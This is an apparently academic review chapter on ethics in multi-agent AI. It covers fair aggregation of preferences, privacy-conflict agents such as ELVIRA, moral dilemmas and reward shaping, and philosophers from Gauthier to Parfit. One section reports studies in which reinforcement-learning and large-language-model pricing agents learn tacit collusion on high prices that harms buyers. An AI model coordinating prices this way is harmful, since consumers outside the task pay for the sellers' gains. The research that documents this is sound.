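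All these calculations assume that a point for Ana is worth the same as a point for Carla. Woodgate and Ajmeri found that every principle in their review needed a definition of welfare before anyone could apply it. Welfare might mean pleasure, satisfied preferences, income, or the ability and resources to do certain things. If Carla has an illness that cold makes worse, the designers might decide that each of her points should count three times.

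| Schedule | Ana | Ben | Carla, counted three times | Total | Lowest | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 10 | 9 | 3 | 22 | 3 | 7 |
| Evenings only | 6 | 7 | 15 | 28 | 6 | 9 |
| All day, with a shared bill | 4 | 4 | 12 | 20 | 4 | 8 |

The schedule with the highest total is now evenings only. Strict equality would mean turning the heating off, because the ill resident's larger numbers under the other schedules put her further from Ana and Ben, yet that is the worst schedule for her. The house and the residents' wishes have not changed, so the designers need to choose and defend a measure of welfare before they pick a principle.

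### Combining preferences in software

In Singh's design, a personal agent represents each user. It records the context, the norms and sanctions that apply, its user's goals, and the values of everyone its action affects. In Singh's example, Frank has promised to share his location with his mother, Grace, who worries about his safety, but he is visiting his aunt Hope, who wants privacy. Frank would enjoy the attention if he shared his location with everyone.

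Frank's agent scores each sharing policy for Frank and for Hope on pleasure, privacy, recognition and safety. For each person and value, it subtracts the policy's score from the best available score, divides the difference by the range between the best and worst scores, and multiplies by a weight to get a shortfall. It then takes the sum of each policy's shortfalls and the largest of them, rescales both to run from 0 to 1 across the policies, and chooses the policy with the lowest average of the two.

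| Share with | Sum of shortfalls | Largest shortfall | Average after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| Common friends | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.00 |
| Grace only | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 |

The agent shares Frank's location with Grace only. This result depends on the weight given to Hope's privacy, which counts three times as much as any other item. If it counted once, the sums would be 1.5, 2 and 3, the largest shortfall would be 1 under every policy, and the agent would share with everyone. The method also differs from maximin, since the largest shortfall concerns one value of one person and is a poor guide to how that person fares overall.

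Singh compared this method with simpler ones in a simulated society whose members had mixed attitudes to privacy. Its average payoff per stakeholder was 1.36, against 1.34 when agents chose the most common sharing policy. The distribution changed more, with the worst-off stakeholder in an interaction getting 0.77 instead of 0.57 and the best-off getting 1.72 instead of 1.84.

### ELVIRA and photographs of several people

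On social networks, the person who uploads a group photo usually decides alone who can see it. The others can ask for its removal or untag themselves, but by then people may have seen it. Mosca and Such (2021), in *ELVIRA*, built an agent for these multi-user privacy conflicts, which King's College London's *Multiuser Privacy* page says also occur in smart homes and cloud services. Each person in the photo has an ELVIRA agent, and the agents work together as follows:

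1. Each agent takes its user's preferred audience, defined by how many links away a viewer may be and how close each relationship on the way must be. If the audiences differ, there is a conflict.
2. The uploader's agent lists the options: everyone's preferred audience and one compromise, each with the photo either in its original form or modified, for example by blurring.
3. Each agent calculates its user's utility for every option. Utility rises with each viewer the user wanted to include and falls with each one left out. Unwanted viewers raise or lower it depending on whether the user minds oversharing. Close contacts count for more than distant ones.
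4. Each agent calculates a value score. The user ranks four broad values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory: openness to change, conservation, concern for others and self-enhancement. The top value counts 4 points, the next 3, then 2 and 1. The agent adds the points if an option promotes the value and subtracts them if it works against it.
5. Each agent multiplies utility by value score, and the uploader's agent adds the products for all users. It recommends the option with the highest total and explains why.

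An option that promotes a user's top two values and works against the lowest would have a value score of 4 + 3 − 1 = 6. Mosca and Such assume that choosing the most private option promotes conservation, choosing someone else's preference promotes concern for others, and getting one's own way promotes self-enhancement.

In one example, Kay uploads a photo that also shows Dan and Zoe. Kay wants the widest audience and Zoe the narrowest. ELVIRA recommends Zoe's audience and gives Kay the explanation that her own choice would neither please the others nor preserve everyone's privacy.

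ELVIRA adds up the users' scores, which is the same kind of rule that disadvantaged Carla. Mosca and Such prove that exchanging the users' identities doesn't change the recommendation, so ELVIRA can't favour someone just for being the uploader. The same person can still lose every time, however, because their preferences are unusual. Multiplying utility by value score, if applied exactly as written, can also make an option look good when it is bad for a user on both counts. For example, a user with a utility of −2 and a value score of −3 adds +6 to the option's total.

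Mosca and Such tested ELVIRA on 500 simulated conflicts in each of three real Facebook networks, with randomly assigned preferences and value rankings. ELVIRA, which considers both utility and the promotion of values, came second on each measure to an agent that considered only that one.

They also analysed responses from 233 people, each of whom judged recommendations from one of four methods in six scenarios. Participants found ELVIRA's recommendations more acceptable than those based on utility alone or on the uploader's choice. ELVIRA's recommendations were not significantly more or less acceptable overall than those based on values alone, but its explanations were more satisfactory. The other people in each conflict were computer-generated, so no participant faced a real friend who disagreed. A recommendation can also be acceptable to most people but unfair to someone. In later work,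 *PACCART*, Di Scala and Yolum (2023) explicitly aimed to support different kinds of users equally.

### Giving reasons for breaking a norm

ELVIRA looks for a single decision for everyone. In other cases, people can act differently and explain their choices. An employee without a mask might tell a colleague that the infection risk is low and that masks aggravate her eczema. If the colleague cares mainly about health, the low risk may be enough of a reason, so she need not mention her eczema.

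In *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience*, Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024) simulated such conflicts with 200 agents. The agents moved between homes, offices, parties, a park and a hospital, and decided whether to wear a mask when they met. Half valued only health, and half valued only freedom, which here meant acting on their own preference about masks. An agent's payoff depended on the place, its values, and the approval or disapproval of the agent it met. For example, wearing a mask added 0.5 in the hospital and subtracted 0.5 in the park.

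After choosing an action, each agent gave a rationale. The observer added any new information to its beliefs and accepted the rationale if its own rules then recommended the same action. Tzeng and colleagues compared three societies. Agents in the first disclosed everything they knew about the situation, and agents in the second disclosed the rule behind their decision. Agents in the third gave value-based rationales, which also included the rule but left out private facts unrelated to either agent's values. Each simulation ran ten times for 30,000 steps.

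| Average result | Disclose everything | Disclose the rule | Value-based rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationales accepted | 58% | 58% | 60% |
| Payoff, from −3 to 3 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Private information withheld | 0% | almost 0% | 25% |
| Departure from the agent's own goal, from 0 to 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

The value-based society did better on acceptance, payoff and privacy, but the gain in acceptance was only two percentage points. Part of the privacy result follows from the design, since some agents were told to disclose everything. The higher payoff also needs careful interpretation. Tzeng and colleagues observed that agents giving value-based rationales met more disapproval than the others at first, then learned to depart from their own goals. In a hospital, for instance, wearing a mask became the norm when meeting a colleague who valued freedom.

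These averages therefore show that agents got along better, but not which agents made the concessions. The average payoff could rise even if the agents that valued freedom made most of them. The simulation also included only two values and assumed that agents could identify each other's values, which people often misjudge.

### When somebody is tempted to defect

In the heating example, nobody is tempted to defect, because the agent sets one schedule for all the residents. There is also no alternative that Ana, Ben and Carla would all prefer to the evenings-only schedule. Threatening retaliation would therefore deter nothing, and an enforceable contract could hold the residents to a schedule only after they had agreed how to weigh Carla's claim against Ana's and Ben's.

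The two problems can occur together if the residents control their own radiators and split the bill. Suppose an extra hour of heating in one room costs 90 cents and is worth 50 cents to the person in it. That person pays only a third of the cost, 30 cents, and so gains 20 cents by turning the radiator on, while each of the others loses 30. If all three do it, each gets 50 cents' worth of warmth and pays 90 cents. They would all be better off without the extra heating, so this is a social dilemma.

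Separate meters would remove the temptation, since each resident would then pay the full 90 cents for something worth 50 cents. But if Carla needs more heat than the others because of her illness, she will have the highest bill. Whether Ana and Ben should help pay it is again a question of fairness, which separate meters don't resolve.

Residents may also be tempted to misreport their preferences. With the original figures, suppose the agent adds up the values that residents report. If Carla claims that evenings only is worth 10 to her instead of 5, its total rises from 18 to 23, and it beats leaving the heating off. Ana can reverse the result by reporting 0 for evenings only instead of 6, which lowers the total to 17. Each has a reason to exaggerate, but if everyone does so, the reports no longer show what anybody wants. Over many decisions, all the residents could be worse off than if they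 had all been honest.

Mosca and Such set this problem aside by assuming that ELVIRA agents cooperate in the calculation. They cite evidence that most photo conflicts occur between people who mean each other no harm, and they leave malicious cases such as revenge porn to future work. But people who mean no harm may still want to get their way, and a user whose agent overstated their scores could win conflicts they would otherwise lose.

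## When is a social dilemma ethically relevant?

Ana, Ben and Carla disagree about what is fair without being in a social dilemma. Some social dilemmas may also raise no moral question, and in others cooperating may be wrong. That depends on what makes a dilemma a moral matter. One answer is that every social dilemma is a moral matter, because defecting makes the other players worse off. A narrower answer is that a moral value or norm has to be at stake. A third is that the players' payoffs leave out what matters most, which is the people outside the game and how the players divide their gains.

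### Harm to the other players

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, a player who defects gains 1 and makes the other player lose 2, whatever the other does. In the four-player public goods game, a player who keeps 10 tokens gains 5 and makes each of the other three lose 5. Under most moral theories, imposing a large loss on others for a smaller gain counts against an action.

Some philosophers go further and treat such games as a clue to what morality is for. In *The Emergence of Norms*, an example given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics*, Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued that some norms exist because they solve problems like the prisoner's dilemma. A norm against defecting lets people reach an outcome that all of them prefer and that none could reach alone.

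Causing someone a loss does not always wrong them. A baker who opens a better shop lowers a rival's income, but few people think this wrongs the rival. A prisoner who confesses to a real felony may add years to an accomplice's sentence, but it is doubtful that the accomplice was entitled to the prisoner's silence. To say that defecting wrongs someone, we need to know what the players owe one another, which we cannot learn from the payoffs.

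The payoffs also have to represent somebody's interests. When an agent in Gathering knocks out its rival, the rival collects fewer apples, but the apples are only numbers in a learning rule. Nobody is hurt unless the rival has interests of its own or its score represents a person's. The same payoff matrix could describe two fishing crews who sink each other's boats, where people would be hurt. A researcher who calls defection unethical is therefore relying on an interpretation of the game as well as its payoffs.

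### Norms and praiseworthy actions

*A Structural Solution to Sequential Moral Dilemmas* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2020) argues that sequential social dilemmas "lack an ethical dimension". First, actions can matter as much as outcomes, since norms may forbid an action whatever its outcome. Second, people in real societies pursue outcomes that fit their society's moral values, even when other outcomes would be better for them personally. A model that contains only payoffs does not represent these norms or values.

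A strict consequentialist, who judges acts only by their outcomes, would reject the first reason. The second is harder to dismiss, because even a consequentialist needs to know which consequences count, and the payoffs may leave some of them out.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues add the missing part with what they call a moral value signature. It has two components:

- **A set of norms.** Each norm comes with a penalty for breaking it.
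- **A scale of praiseworthiness.** This gives every action in every situation a number, which is positive if the action is praiseworthy, negative if it is blameworthy and zero if it is neutral. A forbidden action must have a negative number, and a permitted or obligatory one must not.

The scale covers actions that are good to do but not wrong to leave undone, which philosophers call supererogatory. Their example is the value of civility, in a game where two agents find garbage in the street:

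| Situation | Action | Norm | Praiseworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garbage ahead, another agent close by | throwing the garbage at the other agent | forbidden | negative |
| Garbage ahead | pushing it into a wastebasket | none | positive |
| Any other | any other | none | zero |

A policy is ethically aligned with a value if it never violates a norm and earns as much praise as any policy could, given how the other agents behave. In effect, this definition requires actions that the theory describes as good but optional, such as tidying up garbage. An agent that breaks no rule but leaves the garbage by the roadside is therefore not ethically aligned.

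A sequential moral dilemma is a Markov game that meets two conditions. First, at least one Nash equilibrium is not ethically aligned, so agents that pursue their own rewards may settle into unethical behaviour. Second, at least one combination of policies is ethically aligned for every agent, so ethical behaviour is possible. The definition does not require that the agents be better off if they all behave ethically, or that there be more than one agent. A single agent whose most rewarding policy breaks a norm would also qualify.

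*Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games* (2019) defines an ethical dilemma as a situation in which an agent or coalition cannot avoid consciously choosing which of several statements will be true, for example whether Alice dies or Bob does. Every option is morally objectionable. In a sequential moral dilemma, by contrast, the designer has already specified which behaviour is right, but the agent gets more reward by behaving differently.

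### The public civility game

In the game that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues built, two agents cross a small grid to reach their destinations. A piece of garbage appears at random and may block one of them. An agent can move or push the garbage. Each agent gets a reward of 20 for arriving, loses 1 for each step, and loses 3 if the garbage hits it. The discount factor is 0.7, so each extra step cuts the value of arriving by 30%.

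An agent that acts unethically pushes the garbage out of its way as fast as possible, even into the other agent. One that acts ethically pushes it all the way to a wastebasket. The average long-term payoffs, with the left agent's first, are these:

| | Right agent acts ethically | Right agent acts unethically |
|---|---|---|
| **Left agent acts ethically** | 5.30, 5.30 | 4.37, 6.38 |
| **Left agent acts unethically** | 6.38, 4.37 | 5.45, 5.45 |

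If acting ethically counts as cooperating, then T = 6.38, P = 5.45, R = 5.30 and S = 4.37, so T > P > R > S. Both greed and fear are present, and the only equilibrium is for both agents to act unethically. But the game is not a social dilemma, because that also requires R > P, and here each agent gets 0.15 more when both act unethically than when both act ethically. It is still a moral dilemma with respect to civility, because the equilibrium is not ethically aligned and an ethical alternative exists.

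The reason is that acting unethically raises an agent's payoff by 1.08 and lowers the other's by only 0.93, whatever the other does. In the prisoner's dilemma, the loss is larger than the gain, so two defectors end up worse off than two cooperators. Here, two unethical agents end up better off than two ethical ones, and their combined payoff of 10.90 is the highest in the table.

A utilitarian who counted only these payoffs would therefore recommend throwing the garbage. Condemning it requires either a rule against throwing things at people or concern for someone the payoffs omit, such as the next pedestrian. The result also depends on the penalty the designers assigned to being hit. If that penalty were sufficiently larger than 3, and the agents behaved as before, the loss would exceed the gain and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma.

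Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues solve the moral dilemma by changing the rewards. Each agent's new reward is its original reward, minus a penalty for any norm it breaks, plus a bonus for any praiseworthy action. The penalties and bonuses are large enough if even the worst result of behaving ethically is better for an agent than the best result of behaving unethically. In the original game, the worst ethical result is worth 4.37 and the best unethical result 6.38, so the additions have to close a gap of 2.01 in long-term payoff. The researchers set both the penalty for throwing garbage at the other agent and the bonus for using the wastebasket to 10, and note that infinitely many other values would work.

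They then trained agents with Q-learning in three versions of the game: the original, one with only the penalty, and one with both the penalty and the bonus. They repeated the training and testing 300 times for each version.

| | Steps per trip | Episodes with an injury | Garbage moved aside | Garbage in a wastebasket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 3.68 | 63% | 13% | 13% |
| Penalty only | 4.05 | 0% | 45% | 45% |
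| Penalty and bonus | 4.08 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

With both additions, violence fell from 63% of episodes to none, and civility, measured by how often the garbage ended up in a wastebasket, rose from 13% to 100%. Trips took 0.40 steps longer, and almost all of that delay came with the penalty. Once the agents had stopped throwing garbage at each other, taking it to the wastebasket added only 0.03 steps. The penalty alone ended the violence but left more than half of the garbage outside a wastebasket, so agents could follow the norm without being civil.

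### Who chose the weights?

An obvious objection is that the agents were civil because the designer wrote civility into the rewards and trained them to maximise those rewards. With a signature that assigned praise to throwing garbage at people, the same method could produce "ethically aligned" agents that injure each other whenever they can. On this view, the experiment shows that incentives work and has little to do with ethics.

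Part of this objection is that nothing about civility implies a reward of 10. In a follow-up on the same game, *Building Multi-Agent Environments with Theoretical Guarantees on the Learning of Ethical Policies*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez (2022) calculate the size of the rewards instead of picking it by hand. They keep the agents' own rewards separate from the ethical ones and look for the smallest weight on the ethical rewards that makes behaving ethically each agent's best policy.

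When the garbage is in front of the left agent, its ethical policy gives it −0.59 in its own rewards and 2.4 in ethical rewards. Its best alternative, which breaks no norm but ignores the wastebasket, gives it 0.59 in its own rewards and 0 in ethical rewards. The two are equally good for the agent when −0.59 + 2.4w = 0.59, so the weight w is about 0.49. For the right agent, the equation is 0.59 + 2.4w = 2.27, so w is 0.70. The researchers take the larger weight, add 0.01 to break the tie, and use 0.71 for both agents. In training, the agents learned to use the wastebasket and gave up about 6% of their own rewards.

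The calculation guarantees the result only in games where each agent has a policy that is ethically best whatever the others do. In those games, the scale of the rewards does not matter, because doubling the penalty and the bonus would halve the required weight and the agents would learn the same behaviour. The calculation can determine how strongly to reward tidiness, but the designer must still judge that tidiness is worth a delay.

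One defence of the method is that any test of moral behaviour must get its standard from somewhere, and writing the standard down as norms and scores lets other people inspect it and object to it. Whether selfish learners will meet the standard is a separate question, and the penalty-only results show that the answer can be surprising. The 2020 paper also presents its signature only as a workable model that leaves out much of the richness of moral values.

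*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) observes that most work of this kind has an agent maximise a non-moral reward under ethical constraints, and questions whether following those constraints makes a policy moral. In one of its examples, a program learns constraints on how to play Pac-Man from demonstrations. Such a program may behave exactly as demonstrated even if nothing in it distinguishes a moral rule from a rule of etiquette.

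Other designs reduce how much the programmer decides alone. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes one in which separate judging agents use arguments for and against an action to assess it against moral values. A companion system asks users for their preferences when it encounters a new dilemma. To evaluate agents, *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ranks norms by priority and scores an agent's morality separately from its success at the task, instead of using a single combined reward. In all these designs, someone still has to choose the values, the users or the ranking.

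### When cooperation is wrong

The civility game is a moral dilemma but not a social one. Players can also face a social dilemma that they ought not to solve. Suppose two sellers can each keep their price high or cut it, with the usual payoffs. If both keep their prices high, they get 3 each, and if both cut, they get 2 each. A seller who cuts alone takes the other's customers and gets 4, leaving the other with 1. Each seller therefore gains 1 if both keep their prices high instead of cutting, but suppose the high prices also cost the buyers 4.

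| | Seller A | Seller B | Buyers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cut prices | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Both keep prices high | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma between the sellers, in which cooperating means keeping prices high. High prices lower the total by 2 and leave the worst-off party with 0 instead of 2, so they are worse by both utilitarian and maximin standards. Anything that helps the sellers cooperate, such as an enforceable contract, makes the outcome worse for everyone else.

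Whether a situation is a social dilemma depends on who counts as a player. If the buyers counted, not every player would prefer high prices, and there would be no social dilemma. A researcher who reports that agents "resolved" a social dilemma has therefore already decided whose payoffs to include.

Cooperation that harms outsiders is not necessarily wrong. In a strike, each worker would do better by working while the others stay out, and the workers who stay out harm their employer and its customers. People who agree about all the payoffs may still disagree about whether the strike is justified, because they disagree about what the workers deserve and what the employer may demand.

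### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

The economists Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) studied the two-seller problem in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* by having Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market. In the basic version, two sellers chose among 15 prices in each period and remembered only the previous period's prices. They were not instructed to collude and could not communicate. Sessions ran until neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods, which often took several hundred thousand periods in all.

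The researchers measured the sellers' success by how far profits had risen from the competitive level towards the level a monopolist would achieve:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The competitive level is the Nash equilibrium of a single round. Across the learning settings that Calvano and colleagues tried, Δ ranged from 70% to 90%. The programs had learned to respond to a price cut by lowering prices for a while and then gradually returning to the high ones. The researchers call the price cut a defection and the return to high prices a return to cooperation. These terms are correct in game theory, but a customer would see it the opposite way.

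High prices might instead have come from a failure to learn. To check, the researchers removed the conditions that make punishment possible or worthwhile. Programs with no memory of past prices made only modest extra profits. When they lowered the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35, so that future profits mattered much less, Δ dropped from over 80% to 16%, and up to 12 of those 16 points could have come from the limited list of prices. But the dispute has continued, and later studies have found that some learning rules produce high prices because they explore too little.

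Language models reach high prices much sooner. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told each model in plain words to maximise its firm's long-term profit, without mentioning collusion. The models could observe each other's prices but could not exchange messages. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level, which harmed consumers. A later version of the study found the same result with GPT-5.2.

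Small differences in the wording of the instructions had large effects on prices. Instructions that repeated that long-term profit was important led to higher prices than instructions that mentioned selling more by charging less. Fish and colleagues also rewound some simulations and replaced a model's written reasoning with text about avoiding price wars. The model then set substantially higher prices, which is evidence that reasoning about avoiding price wars was one cause of the high prices.

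In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) placed four sellers in each market and varied which language models controlled them. The models were the cheapest from four companies, with reasoning set to the minimum. When all four sellers used the same model, Claude sellers' profits were 79% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, compared with 72% for Gemini sellers and 24% for DeepSeek sellers.

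GPT sellers achieved none of this gain, but their buyers did not benefit, because prices drifted above even the monopoly level. At such prices, many customers stop buying and the sellers lose profit too. The index measures what sellers gain, so it can be low when prices are fair or when they are so high that they hurt both buyers and sellers.

In Lee's market, each seller earns about 0.08 per period at the competitive price of 1.33 and about 0.20 at the monopoly price of 2.05. A seller that undercuts the others by charging 1.50 earns 0.34, so the temptation to defect is strong. Moving from the competitive to the monopoly price raises the four sellers' combined profit by about 0.48. By the standard formula, consumer surplus, which is the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they do pay, falls by about 0.66. As in the invented example, the buyers lose more than the sellers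 gain.

Real markets also provide some evidence. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. Margins did not rise at stations without local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station had adopted the software. This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, since a tool that merely helped a station understand its customers should have helped a lone adopter too. The researchers had to infer adoption dates from changes in how stations set prices, and they could not tell from margins alone what strategies the software used.

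These cases also show a weakness in judging a dilemma by its norms. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) points out that many jurisdictions outlaw only explicit agreements on prices. Programs that learn to keep prices high without communicating may harm buyers without breaking any such law. Under a moral value signature that contained only the legal norm, with no praise for low prices, those programs would count as ethically aligned. To condemn the programs, the designer would have to notice the buyers and add a norm that protects them.

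### How the players share the gains

Cooperation can also raise a question of fairness among the cooperators. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini opened with the highest prices, and the other sellers benefited from them. DeepSeek collected the largest share of the extra profit, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Sellers that priced a few cents below Gemini took customers from it, and Gemini responded to a new undercut only about one time in five. The same pattern can be more troubling outside a cartel, as in Cleanup, where the permanent cleaner makes everyone else's harvest possible and gets nothing.

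The philosopher Richard Braithwaite applied game theory to ethical questions in a 1954 lecture. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that deciding how to share things justly is often a bargaining problem of the kind John Nash had analysed. In such a problem, two people can both gain from an agreement but disagree about which one, and each gets a fallback outcome if they fail to agree.

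Braithwaite's example was two neighbours, Luke and Matthew, who play the piano and the trumpet and can hear each other through the wall. They have to divide the evenings between them. Matthew would rather they both play at once than have neither play, while Luke would prefer silence. Luke is therefore worse off if the agreement breaks down, and Braithwaite's solution gives Matthew 26 evenings and Luke 17.

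The philosopher John Rawls objected that this division rewards Matthew for being able to make a more effective threat, which has nothing to do with justice. One can reply that Matthew would have less reason to keep an agreement that ignores the fallback outcomes, so it would not last. This is a reason to expect Matthew to get more evenings, but it doesn't show that the division is fair, since an unfair division can also be stable.

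A social dilemma can be ethically relevant because of the harm defectors do, the norms they break, their effects on outsiders, or how the gains are distributed. None of these factors is necessary in every case, and they can conflict. The payoffs alone cannot determine whether a dilemma is ethically relevant, because the same payoff table can describe two fishing crews, two sellers, or two programs that have no interests.

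### Gauthier and morality as a rational agreement

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier used bargaining to explain morality itself, not just fair division. He argued that morality consists of the constraints that rational, self-interested people would accept. He thought people need no such constraints in a perfectly competitive market, because each person's pursuit of gain already leads to a Pareto-optimal outcome. In a prisoner's dilemma, that pursuit doesn't lead to a Pareto-optimal outcome, so each player has a reason to accept a limit on it, provided that the others accept it too.

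It is hard to explain why a rational player would keep the agreement once the other player has cooperated. Gauthier argues that people choose what sort of person to be as well as what to do. A straightforward maximiser always takes the higher payoff, while a constrained maximiser cooperates with those they expect to cooperate and defects against everyone else. Gauthier assumed that people can partly see which sort they are dealing with, so constrained maximisers get opportunities to cooperate that straightforward maximisers miss.

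Suppose that a share r of the population are constrained maximisers. Two of them recognise each other and cooperate with probability p. A constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for a fellow cooperator, and is exploited, with probability q. In all other meetings both players defect. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the averages are:

constrained maximiser = 2 + rp − (1 − r)q

straightforward maximiser = 2 + 2rq

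If half the population are constrained maximisers, with p at 0.8 and q at 0.2, they average 2.3 and straightforward maximisers average 2.2. With p at 0.6 and q at 0.3, the averages are 2.15 and 2.3, so straightforward maximisers do better by exploiting the others. Being trustworthy is therefore an advantage only among people who are good at recognising trustworthiness.

Critics reply that even if people benefit from being disposed to cooperate, cooperating in a particular case may still be irrational. A player who has already convinced their partner that they will cooperate would gain by defecting that one time. Gauthier held that if a disposition is rational, so are the actions that express it, but many philosophers think a rational disposition can lead to irrational acts.

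A more serious objection for the cases in this section is that Gauthier's theory protects only those who can take part in the agreement. The theory need not approve of a cartel, because buyers can bargain too and would not agree to pay more for nothing. Gauthier also held that nobody may come to the bargain with advantages gained by making others worse off. But animals, and people with disabilities so severe that they can offer others nothing in return, cannot take part. Gauthier accepted that a morality based on mutual benefit does not cover them. His critics take this as evidence that he has explained why selfish people cooperate but has left out much of what morality requires. A defender can answer that sympathy may support further duties, although on this theory a person without sympathy would have no reason to honour them.

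### Parfit and dilemmas between unselfish people

Gauthier's players are self-interested, and so are most of the agents in this field. In an article on whether common-sense morality is self-defeating, Derek Parfit (1979) showed that people trying to do their duty can face the same problem. He considered the special duties most people believe they have to their own children, friends and patients.

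Suppose that two parents who cannot communicate each have a choice. Each can give their own child a benefit of 1 or give the other's child a benefit of 2. These numbers are invented, but the structure is Parfit's:

| | Second parent helps the first's child | Second parent helps their own child |
|---|---|---|
| **First parent helps the second's child** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **First parent helps their own child** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

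The numbers are the benefits to the first parent's child and the second parent's child. Whatever the other parent does, each parent can get 1 more for their own child by putting that child first. Both parents do so, and each child gets 1 instead of 2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, although neither parent has acted selfishly. Both followed a morality whose aim is to do the best for their own child, and by following it they both failed to achieve that aim.

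A utilitarian parent would not face this dilemma, because someone who cares equally about both children will give a benefit of 2 rather than 1, whatever the other parent does. The dilemma arises because common-sense morality gives different people different aims. Software agents that serve different people can face the same problem. If each agent loyally puts its own user first every time, all the users can end up worse off.

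Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, proposed revising common-sense morality so that, in these cases, people do what would best achieve their moral aims if everyone did it. Each parent should then help the other's child, because this is how both can do best for their own. Parents therefore keep their special duties and do not have to become utilitarians. But if only one parent does this, that parent's child gets nothing, so Parfit made the duty depend in practice on whether enough other people will also act on it.

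## How do social dilemmas differ from non-social ones?

Parfit's parents face a social dilemma because what happens to each child depends on what both parents do. Other hard moral choices don't depend on anyone else's decision. A doctor who can save a life only by revealing a secret they promised to keep has to weigh two duties, whatever anyone else does. Some researchers in AI ethics call such choices non-social, but they differ on which choices count and rarely define the distinction.

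### How researchers draw the line

Woodgate and Ajmeri first used the distinction to select papers for their review of ethical principles in AI. In the 2022 version, they included work on multiple-user social dilemmas and excluded work on how principles affect "other non-social dilemmas". They did not define "non-social". They found 54 papers in their June 2021 search and 6 more in May 2022.

The version published in 2024 drops the distinction. For that version, Woodgate and Ajmeri report that searches in May 2022, January 2023 and February 2024 contributed 57, 10 and 14 papers. They paired a term for the technology, such as "AI", "agent" or "multiple-user", with a term from ethics, such as "utilitarianism" or "do no harm". They included work on ethical principles in AI and on fairness to individuals and groups, and excluded work on multiple-user systems if it didn't consider ethics.

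Woodgate and Ajmeri sort the papers in their review into three categories, covering decisions by an individual agent, decisions that a central mechanism makes for several agents, and decisions that several agents make separately. Counting each work once, the review's tables list 17 works in the first category, 14 in the second and 5 in the third. Games like the prisoner's dilemma belong in the third. This sorting suggests that Woodgate and Ajmeri consider a dilemma social when several people have a stake in it, even if only one system decides.

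The review identifies 21 ethical principles. Utilitarianism is common in the papers, "do no harm" is rare, and many papers refer to "deontology" or "consequentialism" without specifying a version. These findings come from a small sample of the field. The first search returned 3.74 million results on Google Scholar, and the reviewers looked at the first five pages before following up citations. They read only papers in English and left non-Western ethical traditions to future work.

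Other researchers distinguish the two by who decides. *Computational Machine Ethics*, a survey, focuses on single-agent methods and treats decisions in multi-agent systems as a separate topic. In *Dealing with ethical conflicts in autonomous agents and multi-agent systems*, Belloni, Berger and colleagues (2015) use four categories of ethical conflict rather than two: within one agent, between an agent and the principles of its system, between an agent and a human, and among several agents. A single case can involve more than one of these.

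### When duties conflict

Philosophers usually define a moral dilemma as a situation in which a person ought to do each of two things and can do either, but not both. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied France who could leave to join the Free French forces or stay with his mother, who depended on him. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The student has no comparable way out, because each option means abandoning someone or something he owes loyalty to.

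Some philosophers deny that such dilemmas are possible. They argue as follows:

1. Suppose a person ought to do A and ought to do B, but cannot do both.
2. If someone ought to do A and ought to do B, they ought to do both.
3. If someone ought to do something, they can do it.
4. The person can therefore do both, which contradicts the first step.

On this view, one of the two duties must give way, even if it is hard to tell which. Bernard Williams rejected the second step instead. He pointed out that people who make the best choice available may still reasonably regret what they left undone, as if the other duty still applied. His opponents reply that regret doesn't prove wrongdoing, since people also regret harm they could not have avoided.

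Ruth Barcan Marcus argued that a dilemma does not show that a moral code contradicts itself. She imagined a card game in which black cards beat red ones and high cards beat low ones. The rules conflict when a red ace meets a black two, but a lucky deal could avoid every such conflict. She concluded that people should arrange their lives and institutions so that their duties conflict less often.

Duties can also conflict between people. Suppose two nurses have each promised the last free bed to a different patient. Only one of them can keep her promise, and neither is tempted to put herself first. Adding a second agent is therefore not enough to create the structure of a prisoner's dilemma.

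### The trolley problem

Philippa Foot introduced the best-known one-agent case in 1967. The driver of a runaway trolley must steer onto one of two tracks, one with five workers on it and the other with one. Judith Jarvis Thomson later gave the choice to a bystander at a switch, and compared it with a case in which the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Many people would turn the trolley but would not push the man, although each act would kill one person to save five.

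Four of the principles in Woodgate and Ajmeri's review give these verdicts:

| Principle | Turning the trolley | Pushing the man |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism: maximise total welfare | required | required |
| Maximin: help the worst-off | no verdict | no verdict |
| Do no harm: never cause harm | forbidden | forbidden |
| Double effect: harm may be a side effect but not a means | permitted | forbidden |

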